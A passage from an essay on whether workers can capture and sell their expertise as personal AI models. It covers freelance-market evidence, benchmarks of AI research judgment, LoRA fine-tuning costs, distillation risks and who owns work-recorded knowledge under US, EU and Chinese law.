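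Two further comparisons provide better evidence that clients had begun to treat workers as interchangeable. Before ChatGPT, workers with strong profiles won more contracts than workers with weak ones. By the last year of the data, this gap had narrowed by an extra 10.3% in the most exposed work. Demand also shifted by 7.9% from more expensive workers towards cheaper ones in that year. Over the whole period since ChatGPT, that shift was only 3.2%, too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for it depends on the last year of data.

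Clients might have stopped trusting profiles because AI can write them. That probably explains some of the change, but education, work history and ratings also came to matter less, and those are harder to fake with a chatbot. A more serious limitation is that Siddiq and Zhang saw most of each profile only as it stood in March 2026, and their data leave out workers who had closed their accounts by then. Freelance jobs are also short and have clear deliverables, which makes freelancers easier to compare than long-serving employees.

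Clients still hire people. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), graphic design, video, software testing and web development each make up a much larger share of Upwork job posts than of ChatGPT conversations. That could be because those jobs need skills AI lacks, or because clients would rather not do the work themselves, even with AI's help. Only the first reason would help someone trying to sell her expertise.

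### Two tests of research judgment

People who accept that AI can learn routine skills often say that judgment will still require humans. Two 2026 tests of judgment in AI research gave opposite results, apparently because only one had a clear measure of success.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well contestants choose experiments and learn from the results. It set eight problems, such as selecting data for training a language model, and gave each contestant up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The contestant decided what to try, and a separate AI system wrote all the code, so programming skill did not affect the result. The human contestants were 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, and only the best of their attempts counted.

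The best human needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a wide margin of error, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with the model cost $282 on average and a run with a human expert cost $9,123. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These problems suited AI in one important way, because scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, since the humans always had the scores. But the result fits the idea that AI's judgment is better when it can check itself often. The models were also worse than the experts at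 telling a real improvement from random variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the experts' submissions, so this result does not show a human advantage. The test also did not measure the ability to pick a problem worth solving, because everyone was given the problems.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that ability by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. An AI system had written the proposals, and experienced safety researchers had scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated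 77% for another human researcher. Most models did little better than guessing, though with 92 pairs each result could be off by about ten percentage points.

The experts were not very reliable judges themselves, since they agreed with one another only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% applies to the pairs that remained after the discussion and filtering. Because nobody scored the proposals by how the research turned out, a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. So Baig and colleagues showed that models do not yet share experts' preferences, which is weaker than showing that experts judge better.

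An adjuster's work includes judgment of both kinds. When she estimates the cost of a repair, the bill arrives a few weeks later and shows how close she was. An insurer with thousands of estimates and bills can train and test a model on them, much as in TasteVal. Deciding which claims to investigate is more like TASTE. If she approves a fraudulent claim, the company may never find out, so its records don't show which of her decisions were mistakes. Other jobs also differ in how soon results arrive. A programmer trying to make a website faster gets quick feedback. A publisher choosing a first novel, or a lawyer deciding whether to sue, may wait years for a result that depends partly on luck.

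Judgment without quick feedback therefore looks like the safer kind to have. But it is harder to sell, because a buyer cannot easily tell whether the seller is any good at it. AI can also learn some of it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading general models to judge the quality of research ideas in management, and the models did barely better than chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions gained much of the judgment that the general ones lacked. Particular editors made each decision, but the training data combined the choices of many editors. A publisher with such a record could train a model without persuading any one editor to sell her expertise.

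### Which knowledge is still scarce

AI still needs some knowledge from people, but this claim is weakest for the knowledge that a personal model could most easily hold. This is easiest to see by dividing what the adjuster knows into general skill, knowledge of her firm, recent local facts, and relationships or reputation.

General skill is what she could use at any insurer, such as reading a policy or estimating the cost of a new kitchen. Many people have it, and the customer service and Upwork studies suggest that AI is adding to the supply. It is the least scarce of the four wherever results are easy to check. Her sense of which claims deserve a second look is probably scarcer for now, but she would have to convince a buyer that it is unusually good.

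Her knowledge of the firm includes which exceptions its managers allow and why the claims system rejects certain forms. Few people outside the company know these things, but they are of little use there, so they would not bring her many outside offers. Inside the company, her colleagues know much of this too, and some of it is in files the insurer already has or in recordings it could start making. Most workers in the survey by Cullen and colleagues said they knew things that their employer's documentation left out, so replacing her would still cost the insurer something, roughly what it loses while somebody else learns the job. In the customer service study, AI cut the time needed to learn the job from more than six months to two months.

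Local facts can be very scarce when they are new, but they soon go out of date. After a hailstorm, an adjuster who has spent the morning phoning builders may be the only person at the insurer who knows which of them can start that week. A month later that information is useless, and a model trained on it would give bad advice. The insurer keeps needing new facts from someone, which gives that person some bargaining power. But the insurer could get them from anyone willing to make the calls, and increasingly from an AI system that makes the calls itself. The adjuster would be in a stronger position if the builders would talk only to her.

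That would be a relationship, and relationships are probably the scarcest of the four, since the trust belongs to the other people involved. A claimant's lawyer who has dealt with the adjuster for ten years may accept her word that an offer is final. A model could imitate how she writes to him, but he would have no reason to believe it unless he thought she stood behind it. Reputation among strangers seems less secure. On Upwork, ratings and past reviews lost about as much weight as the other parts of a worker's profile, perhaps because clients use them to predict the quality of the work, and AI has made that quality more even. The lawyer, by contrast, trusts the adjuster because she has kept her promises to him before. If the insurer replaced her, it would still have her files, but the lawyer would have to find out whether he could trust her successor.

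## Whether one person's expertise can be put in a model that person controls

The adjuster cannot transfer a lawyer's trust in her to a model, but she could try to transfer her judgment about which claims to question, what to ask and how much to offer. The model would have to match her judgment closely enough that a buyer preferred it to a general one, and she would have to control who used it. Making a model of her judgment is already cheap, but making it a close match and keeping control of it are harder.

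### From claim files to a personal model

She would begin by collecting records of what she knew at the time of each old claim and what she then did. If the final repair bill is still in the file when the model is trained to make her first estimate, the model will learn to copy the bill. Suppose she handled 300 claims a year for twenty years and wrote about 1,250 words on each. That makes 6,000 claims and 7.5 million words, or roughly 10 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The warranty model's dataset had more than 300 times as many claims.

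A company can get more training data from a small collection by having a language model write practice examples from it. For example, a note that she cut an offer because the damp was older than the storm could become a question about when damp matters, a contrasting claim where it doesn't, and an explanation of the difference. Workshop Labs plans to do this and to invent new ways to collect data, according to its job advertisement *Machine Learning Research Engineer*. Gwern explains that a model fine-tuned on a fact in one wording tends to memorize that wording, and may then fail to recall the fact when someone asks about it differently, so training on paraphrases and practice questions should help.

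The practice examples can also misrepresent her reasoning. If her note doesn't explain a decision, the language model may invent a sensible reason that wasn't hers, and her model would then be trained on a general model's reasoning as if it were her own.

Fine-tuning comes next. The model predicts each token in an example, and the training program changes some of its numbers so that the correct token becomes more likely. The usual low-cost method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains an adapter, the kind of add-on that Mo and colleagues used. Take a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, the adapter for it consists of a matrix *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns and a matrix *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. *A* reduces the 4,096 numbers coming in to 16, and *B* turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections. The two contain

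*16 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 16 = 131,072*

numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*, or one for every 128. After training, the owner can keep the adapter separate or add it permanently to the base model. Thinking Machines gives the formula for adding it, which at rank 16 is

*new W = W + (α/16) × B × A*

where α is a setting that controls how strongly the adapter acts.

The saving may reduce quality. LoRA often produces worse output than training all the weights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), though Thinking Machines said in September 2025 that its own version could match full training. Gwern accepts that the two are about equal at first, but he wants to train on billions of tokens per person, so he expects an adapter to fall behind eventually. The adjuster's 10 million tokens would probably not exceed an adapter's capacity.

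In the last step, she reads the model's answers to new claims and corrects the bad ones, and her corrections become further training examples. She should keep some claims out of training altogether, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the model has learned how she decides or has only memorized her past decisions.

### Notes, weights and a model that keeps learning

Instead of training a model, she could give a general model written notes or let it search her old files. She can correct a note in a minute, delete it for good, and use it with a different base model next year. Notes work well for facts, such as which repair shops pad their estimates. Gwern, who favors training the weights, concedes that a model usually makes better use of information in its context window than of the same information learned through fine-tuning.

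He objects that notes cannot supply a way of thinking that the base model lacks. In his experience, a chatbot given 100,000 tokens of his writing still does not write like him. A model that can search old files may fail to do so when they contain something relevant. For the adjuster, the natural way to combine the methods would be to keep facts in notes and train the weights on her habits of judgment.

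Gwern wants to go further and have the model keep training while it works, a technique called dynamic evaluation. An ordinary chatbot's weights do not change as people use it, so their corrections are lost unless something saves them. With dynamic evaluation, the adjuster's correction would change the weights before the model handled the next claim. Learning from a token takes about twice as much computation as reading it, so he estimates that such a model would cost at least three times as much to run as an ordinary one of the same size. Mixing in some older general text to keep the model from forgetting its other abilities might add only 5%.

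He would also have the model ask its owner questions. Most claims are routine, so daily records contain little evidence of what she would do in a strange case. One way to find good questions is to train several slightly different copies of the model and see where they give different answers. If they differed over a policyholder who reported a leak eight months late because she was in hospital, the adjuster's answer would be more useful for training than another hundred ordinary leak claims. Running three copies that all keep learning would cost more than six times as much as one ordinary model, by Gwern's estimate, although a personal model might offset some of that by being smaller.

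Researchers have tested many of these techniques separately, but Gwern knows of no company that offers an acceptable version of the whole system. In summer 2026 he was exploring a simple prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. He planned to test how well it predicted recent comments kept out of training, and whether it could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish unchanged. He has published the plan but no results. He is also an unusually easy subject ("If the idea works at all, it should work for me"), having spent years writing things down partly for this purpose.

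### How close the copies come

The best evidence on imitation concerns people's opinions and prose. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. The model matched a person's answers 85% as often as that person did. A model given only a few demographic facts about each person reached 71%, so much of the match did not depend on the interviews.

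In a harder test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models given those people's detailed answers to earlier surveys, using 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the model's was about 0.2, where 1 would mean that the model tracked the differences between people perfectly and 0 that it did not track them at all. The detailed data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The models' answers also varied less than the people's.

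I would not read these results as contradictory, because a model can agree with people often simply by knowing what most people think.

The adjuster can charge extra only for judgments that a general model would not make, and those seem to be the hardest to copy.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that training the weights made a large difference to how well a model imitated an author's style. Trained writers and AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared them without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both closeness of style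 and quality. Fine-tuning a model and producing the passages cost a median of $81 per author. This supports Gwern's view that chatbots imitate him badly because of how companies train them to behave, and that further training can undo much of it. The result is less encouraging about control, because the method needed only the published books and not the author's help.

But an adjuster sells decisions, and a model could copy her style while missing her judgment. An older experiment came closer to testing someone's professional thinking. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of Daniel Dennett and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett picked his real answer from a set of five 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary participants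 did little better than chance. Today's models are much stronger, but a buyer who isn't an expert may still be unable to tell a good copy of an expert from a merely plausible one.

A convincing test of the adjuster's model would use a few hundred recent claims that the model had never seen. It would compare the model's decisions with hers, with another experienced adjuster's, and with those of a general model given her notes. She should also decide some of the claims again after several months, to show how consistent she is. Even a close match would only show that the model decides claims as she does. The insurer would also want to know whether her decisions save it money.

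### What the owner still depends on

If a model's copy of an expert's skill is good enough, her control over it depends first on the base model. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 502* gives an adapter's size in megabytes and a full model's in gigabytes, and one base model can serve many people's adapters. This makes her adapter cheap to host, but she still needs access to the base model.

Users of Tinker, Thinking Machines' customization service, can download either the adapter or a complete merged model, according to the company's *Manage Checkpoints*. Their contractual right to do so is narrower. Under the *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines "may permit" downloads of weights from certain open models that existed on January 10, 2026, together with the user's changes to them. The terms exclude the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing, although it claims no ownership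 of users' changes to those models.

The company has since released its own model, Inkling, with full weights available, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), so anyone who tunes Inkling can also get the base model. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, launched on November 5 without its weights. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines promised to release them the following week under a permissive license, once outside safety testing was complete. Until a company releases a model's weights, customers can run their adapters for that model only through the company.

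Several other terms would matter to the adjuster. Thinking Machines promises not to train its models on customers' data, but it may review that data to enforce its rules. It can remove a model or suspend an account without notice. If the contract ends, it will try to keep her files available for 30 days, unless it ended the contract because she broke the rules. Its liability is generally limited to the greater of $100 or a year's fees, which would cover little of the cost of replacing twenty years of recorded judgment.

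She might not get that far, because the standard terms forbid uploading health or financial information, and a typical injury claim contains both. A large company can negotiate its own agreement, but one adjuster probably can't. Workshop Labs hoped its planned encryption would make private data safe to upload. Its advertisement also called for safeguards against dangerous uses, which are harder to enforce when the company can't see what people are training. The advertisement gives no evidence of how well the system worked.

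#### Computing power

Training costs very little at the prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. The table below uses them to calculate the cost of one training pass over the adjuster's 10 million tokens. The storage figures assume that the owner compresses each of the model's numbers to four bits, a common way to save memory.

| Base model | Numbers in the model | Storage at four bits | One training pass |
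|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | about 18 GB | about $12 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | about 300 GB | $15 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | about 490 GB | about $56 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 1,400 GB | $320 |

The bill would be higher because she would also train on practice examples and probably make several attempts, but the cost of computing should not stop her. Her time reviewing answers would cost far more.

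Running the resulting model without a host is harder. Raffel points out that the smallest model in the table runs at a useful speed on a good laptop and scores about as well on one general index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025. The other three are stronger but need hardware that few people own, so for now most users would have to run them on someone else's machine. Raffel admits that even choosing a local model is confusing, because the user has to weigh its size, its speed and how far to compress it.

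#### New base models and changing rules

Base models also go out of date quickly. Thinking Machines retired 19 of them from Tinker on June 12, 2026, including all six from Meta's Llama family, and users can no longer train or run them there. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommends replacing the Llama models with Qwen models and advises users not to depend on any particular model. An adapter made for Llama will not work on Qwen, so users had to train a new one unless they had downloaded both the adapter and its base model and could run them elsewhere.

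Even an owner with her own copy of a model would want to retrain her adapter for a newer one. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on a broad index of AI ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines had previewed less than four months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). On a test of automating work tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%. An adjuster who kept the older model to preserve her adapter would give up these large gains.

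Retraining is cheap if she has kept her records, corrections and test claims. Gwern would store these in a single log that only grows, so that a new base model can learn from the whole history. The log stays useful longer than the weights. If someone owns an adapter but has lost the right to use the records behind it, the adapter will be obsolete within a year or so.

The base model's maker may also restrict what she does with it. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's released weights and any modified version. It forbids automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including insurance decisions, so her model could recommend a settlement but not settle a claim by itself. The policy also forbids using the weights to impersonate real people, which could be a problem if her model writes to claimants in her voice and she doesn't see the letters. The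 company can change the policy at any time, and anyone who keeps using the weights accepts the new version. It is less clear how far such a policy binds someone who received the weights under a permissive license.

### Selling answers without giving away the skill

Suppose she solves all of this and rents her model to an insurer without handing over the file. The insurer sends a claim, receives a decision and keeps both. If it sends 500 claims a month, after a year it has 6,000 answered claims, as many as she used to train the model. It can then fine-tune its own model on them and stop renting hers.

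This is distillation, and AI companies use it routinely. Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, adds that this data was used only at the start of that phase, and that most of the phase's computing went into having the model practice tasks and learn from the results. An insurer could similarly train a model first on the adjuster's answers and then on what its claims eventually cost, and this copy might end up better than the original.

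The insurer would need to copy only how she handles the kinds of claims it receives. Gwern's method of asking well-chosen questions, which makes her expertise quick to capture, would also make it quick for the insurer to copy. The insurer could train a few rough copies, find the claims on which they disagreed, and pay for her model's decisions on only those claims.

Limiting how many questions a customer may ask stops the insurer from sending a hundred thousand invented claims over a weekend. But it also caps her income, and the insurer can still accumulate her answers by sending real claims at an ordinary pace. She could make each answer less useful by leaving out her reasons, but an insurer that has to justify its decisions to policyholders may be unwilling to pay for unexplained ones.

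A contract can forbid the buyer to train on the expert's answers, require it to delete them and set damages for a breach. This would deter a large insurer that fears a lawsuit. But she would have difficulty detecting a breach, because her answers would be stored in ordinary claim files alongside the work of the insurer's own staff, and a model trained on those files would not show whose work it had learned from. To find out, she would need a right to inspect the insurer's training data and enough money to exercise it.

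Confidential computing protects against another party, the operator of the machine the model runs on. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a system in which the user's computer and a sealed-off part of a remote machine first agree on a temporary secret key. The remote machine then proves that it has a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in confidential mode. Messages travel encrypted, and only the sealed-off part can decrypt them. With this system, the adjuster could run her model in a data center whose staff could not read its weights or the insurer's claims.

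The insurer would still receive the answers it pays for. Encryption can even make copying harder to notice. If she cannot see the claims customers send, she cannot tell whether someone is submitting the cases most useful for training a replacement, unless a program inside the sealed-off part checks for it.

Her best protection may be to keep learning, since the insurer's copy would lack whatever she worked out later. But the insurer would have little reason to pay again for the old skill. In the earlier example, the insurer could halve her pay because it could build a replacement that yielded 50. Her answers would give it the material to build that replacement, so the price of the first year's access would need to cover later years when the insurer may no longer need her.

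## Who owns expertise that is recorded at work

All of this assumes that the adjuster is allowed to train a model on her old cases. Those cases are stored on the insurer's servers, and she wrote most of the notes in them while the insurer was paying her. No single US law determines who owns her expertise. Copyright, trade secret law, her contract and privacy statutes each cover part of it, and some of it belongs to nobody.

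### What US law gives the employer

Under the Copyright Act of 1976, whatever an employee writes within the scope of her job is a work made for hire, and the employer counts as its author unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, as the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa explains in *AI and Captured Capital* (2025). The insurer therefore owns the copyright in the adjuster's claim notes, emails and settlement letters by default. An independent adjuster, whom an insurer might hire after a hurricane, is usually better placed because a contractor keeps the copyright in her reports unless she signs it away, though her contract may well require her to.

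But copyright covers the wording of a note, not the reasoning behind it, because the Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes and methods. If the adjuster has worked out that a certain pattern of stains means an old leak, the insurer cannot use copyright to stop her from applying that insight for a rival. She also cannot use copyright to stop the insurer from building an AI that learns it from her files.

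Trade secret law can protect know-how. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws, the information must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The insurer's list of fraud warning signs could qualify, and so could its limits on what each adjuster can settle without approval. An adjuster generally can't avoid the law by memorizing this information instead of copying it. Confidentiality clauses often cover almost anything the employer has not published, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce a clause so broad that it would keep a person from working in her field.

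Under an old exception, an employee may take the general knowledge, skill and experience she gained in one job to the next. *Whose Knowledge Is It?* (p4sc4l, 2026), a briefing written by the AI model Claude and so not an authority by itself, describes this as the rule in every US state. It adds that recordings of an expert at work fit neither of the usual categories, because they are neither skill that she carries with her nor a work in the copyright sense.

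Judges developed the exception for people, who cannot leave part of their memory behind when they change jobs. A court can order a former employee to return documents, but not to forget how to inspect a roof. A personal model is more like the documents, because she can delete it or retrain it without certain files. A judge therefore has less reason to accept her skill being mixed with the insurer's secrets in a model than in her head. The law on this is unsettled, but recording her expertise in a model probably weakens her claim to it.

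Her contract may decide the matter before any of these doctrines applies. Many contracts assign to the employer whatever an employee invents in connection with her job. Ajunwa notes that even without such a clause, courts have tended to make employees hand over patent rights when the employer hired them to solve a problem and the invention came out of that work. California restricts assignment clauses for inventions people make in their own time with their own equipment, but the restriction doesn't apply if the invention relates to the employer's business, as a claims model plainly would.

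### Leaving with a model trained on work emails

Suppose the adjuster resigns to join a rival insurer. Her own laptop holds an adapter she trained on notes she wrote at home and several thousand work emails she had forwarded to herself. Her contract has an ordinary confidentiality clause and doesn't mention AI.

| What she has | May she keep it? | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| The skill in her head | Yes, but she may not use trade secrets she remembers | The old employer, over the secrets |
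| Notes made at home about general methods | Probably, if they contain no secrets or case details and her contract doesn't assign them | The old employer |
| Emails she wrote at work | Not without permission | The old employer, over copyright and confidentiality |
| Emails from claimants, doctors and lawyers | Not without permission | The old employer, and possibly the senders or a privacy regulator |
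| The insurer's fraud signs and settlement limits | No | The old employer, over trade secrets |
| The adapter trained on the mixture | Doubtful | Any of these |

The adapter is the hard case. Courts are still working out when training on copyrighted text is lawful, but using an employer's emails to build a tool for its competitor looks hard to defend. The insurer may not need a copyright claim, because it could sue her for breaking the confidentiality clause when she forwarded the emails. If the emails contained trade secrets, it could also ask a court to stop her from using the model, and sue the rival if the rival knew or should have known where the model's knowledge came from.

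She can't solve the problem by deleting the emails afterwards, because no method reliably removes one document's influence from an adapter. She would have to delete the adapter and train a new one on material that is hers. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed this kind of remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. A careful owner would keep her own material apart from her employer's from the start and train a separate adapter on her own.

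Legal risk can reduce the model's price even if nobody sues. Suppose the rival expects the model to add 20 to its output but sees a one-in-four chance of a lawsuit costing 60. The expected cost of the lawsuit is 15, which leaves 5 for the rival and the seller to bargain over.

The same problem arises for people who sell old work to AI companies. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). A contractor who misjudges what is confidential may break a promise to her former employer. She may also have no right to license a spreadsheet that contains nothing confidential.

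### What Meta recorded, and how it stopped

Keystrokes and mouse movements are hardly works of authorship, so the rule on works made for hire does not obviously cover them. Meta did not need that rule to apply when it began recording its US employees' computers in April 2026. The program, the Model Capability Initiative, covered a list of approved apps and websites and was meant to teach AI agents ordinary skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According to a staff memo that Roytburg relays, employees could help just by doing their daily work.

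The approved list included Gmail, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that anyone with concerns might avoid checking personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer. When an employee asked about opting out, he answered that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". He expected agents to do most of the work eventually, with employees directing and reviewing them. Meta promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews. The same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

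Heise's *After protests* reports that when Meta conceded the half-hour pause in June, it also let people apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive material or had slow connections at home. The software would also summarize activity instead of recording the exact words people typed. Meta said that strict controls let only a few engineers see the raw data.

Later that month an engineer discovered that staff across the company could open data from Meta's employee-tracking program. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice referred to employee data in 45,000 tables, including private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed anything improperly. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) reports that on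 June 22 Meta announced it would pause the program while it investigated.

More than 1,800 employees eventually signed the petition to scrap the program. The program was still suspended in mid-September but had not been cancelled, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the program returned. Meta had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them.

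It is hard to tell how much of this the employees won. Two months of protest brought modest concessions, and the recording stopped only after the leak, though the protests probably made the leak more embarrassing. Suspending the program did not by itself deprive Meta of what it had already recorded. Meta controlled the recording and the data because it owned the laptops and the servers, and no general US law required it to stop.

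Meta's headquarters are in California, whose unusually strong privacy law covers employees. They have the right to know what their employer collects, get a copy, request corrections and deletions, limit the use of sensitive information, and stop the employer from selling or sharing their data. Ajunwa thinks the right to stop a sale implies some ownership. But a company can train its own model on its staff's data without selling the data, so this right doesn't cover the use that matters most here. The right to a copy would be more useful to someone building a personal model, although it doesn't free her from a confidentiality clause.

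### More power to refuse in Europe

European privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from running the program there, according to Platformer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. An employee's consent rarely counts, because she may not feel free to refuse. Employers therefore often rely on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the employee's interests. An insurer that recorded calls to check their quality also can't assume it may use them to train an AI that answers calls. *Whose Knowledge Is It?* calls data protection law the sharpest existing constraint on capturing expertise.

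But the regulation doesn't make the adjuster the owner. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, but the right to receive it in a reusable format and take it elsewhere applies only where the employer relies on consent or a contract to process it. An employer that relies on its legitimate interest doesn't have to provide this. The GDPR also stops applying to records once a company has made them truly anonymous, and a model can still learn from those records how to settle claims.

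Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become 'skills'* that tacit knowledge itself falls outside both data protection and copyright. EU trade secret law lets employees keep using skills they have "honestly acquired" in the normal course of their work, much like the American exception. Copyright varies by country. In Germany, for example, the employee remains the author of what she writes, but her employer generally gets the rights needed to use it.

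A European adjuster therefore has more power than an American one to refuse a use of her data, but hardly more power to take the data away and sell it. Her power to refuse depends on the enforcement of these rules at work, which the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes as fragmented and inadequate.

### Colleagues turned into skills

Employers in China found a way to copy workers without training a model. An AI "skill" is a package of instructions and workflows that an agent can call on. On March 30, 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill, a free tool he had developed in four hours. A user uploads a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and other documents, and the tool creates an agent that imitates how the colleague worked and communicated. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes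 such a clone at a gaming media company in Shandong. The company made it with the departing employee's consent, and it answers routine questions, organizes spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations. A source at the company admitted that the clone was not as smart as the employee.

Zhou said he wanted to preserve knowledge that usually disappears when people leave. Many workers saw a threat, particularly because some companies had started requiring staff to submit skills. Within days Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites a skill file so that the file still looks professional but no longer contains the useful part. China Daily tried the tool on advice to open a feature article with a person in a specific scene. The tool replaced it with advice that openings can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

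Deng's tool drew more than 4 million views, according to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own reporting. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers identify the judgment that would be hardest to replace, so they can hand over standard procedures and keep that judgment to themselves.

These tools let people secretly withhold their knowledge, which limits what they can gain. A worker who refuses openly can ask for a price, but one who submits an empty file mostly gains time, and her employer may discipline her if it notices. The tools also don't protect the chat logs an employer already has, which colleague.skill uses. Still, the response fits the finding by Cullen and colleagues that people become less willing to share data once they understand it can train AI.

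#### What Chinese law protects

Chinese law protects a person's identity better than her know-how. Under the Civil Code, an AI-generated voice or style that people can recognize as hers may infringe her personality rights. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings a company had supplied to make an AI voice. The company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include the right to license an AI copy of her voice. The adjuster would need the same distinction between owning a recording and owning what a machine can learn from it. But this protection depends on recognition, and few people could recognize the adjuster's way of valuing a damaged kitchen as they would a voice.

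China's Personal Information Protection Law also limits what employers may do with staff data. For example, any data they process for personnel management must be necessary for that purpose. Employees struggle to enforce these limits, mainly because they can rarely prove that a company used their data to train a particular model, as Caixin Global notes. Litigation is also slow and expensive. Caixin gives the example of Li Yao, a former video editor who found a clone of her voice in her old company's advertisements. She spends her evenings searching for these videos and reporting them, while new ones replace those that come down.

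Chinese courts have also begun to rule that adopting AI does not automatically justify changing a worker's job without her agreement. These rulings can affect her bargaining power even though they give her no rights in her data. In the earlier example, the insurer's AI yielded 60 without the adjuster, so her pay fell to 20. If dismissing her unlawfully would cost the insurer 30, its fallback drops from 60 to 30 and her pay rises to 35. She loses this protection if she resigns.

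Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted by Hou, distinguishes the work data that a company may own from the broader abilities an employee builds over years. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because the company can reproduce many of those abilities from the data. Qian and Yu add that it is often unclear whether a skill came from the firm's training or the worker's own development. An insurer that paid for an adjuster's courses and gave her twenty years of cases would have some claim to what she learned.

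### What Ajunwa would change

Ajunwa calls workers' data "captured capital", because firms can profit from using or selling it and workers are under pressure to give it up. She considers John Locke's argument that people own what their labor creates, but finds it inadequate because it would require putting a price on each person's contribution, and the data is mostly valuable when combined.

She answers the objection about works made for hire by arguing that intellectual property law concerns finished products, while workers' data is an ingredient in something else. This argument is more convincing for keystrokes than for emails. A settlement letter is already a finished work when the adjuster sends it, and the insurer holds the copyright whatever it later does with the letter. Even if the employer has no copyright in the keystrokes, the worker doesn't necessarily own them. If nobody owns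 them, the company that has the recordings can keep using them.

Ajunwa's practical proposals don't all depend on settling who owns the data. In one, the data gives workers a stake in the company, and they elect a data council at each firm to bargain over what the firm collects and how it uses the data. In another, workers in the same sector license their data collectively, as actors have begun to do with copies of their voices. She also proposes a guaranteed income for people displaced by AI, funded by taxes on companies that automate.

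She acknowledges serious difficulties. Council members may know little about AI and accept quick money without foreseeing the consequences. Licensing needs unions, which many workers don't have, and the guaranteed income would be hard to enact. Some corporate law scholars also doubt that company leaders would protect workers beyond what serves shareholders unless outside rules forced them to.

A council's leverage would depend on its legal powers. If it could veto the training of a claims model, the insurer would have to offer something for its agreement, but if it only had a right to be heard, the insurer could train the model anyway. A guaranteed income could strengthen the worker's own position by making it easier to quit. However, Ajunwa's version is for people AI has displaced, so an adjuster who resigned to protect her files might get nothing.

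### Rights for a workforce

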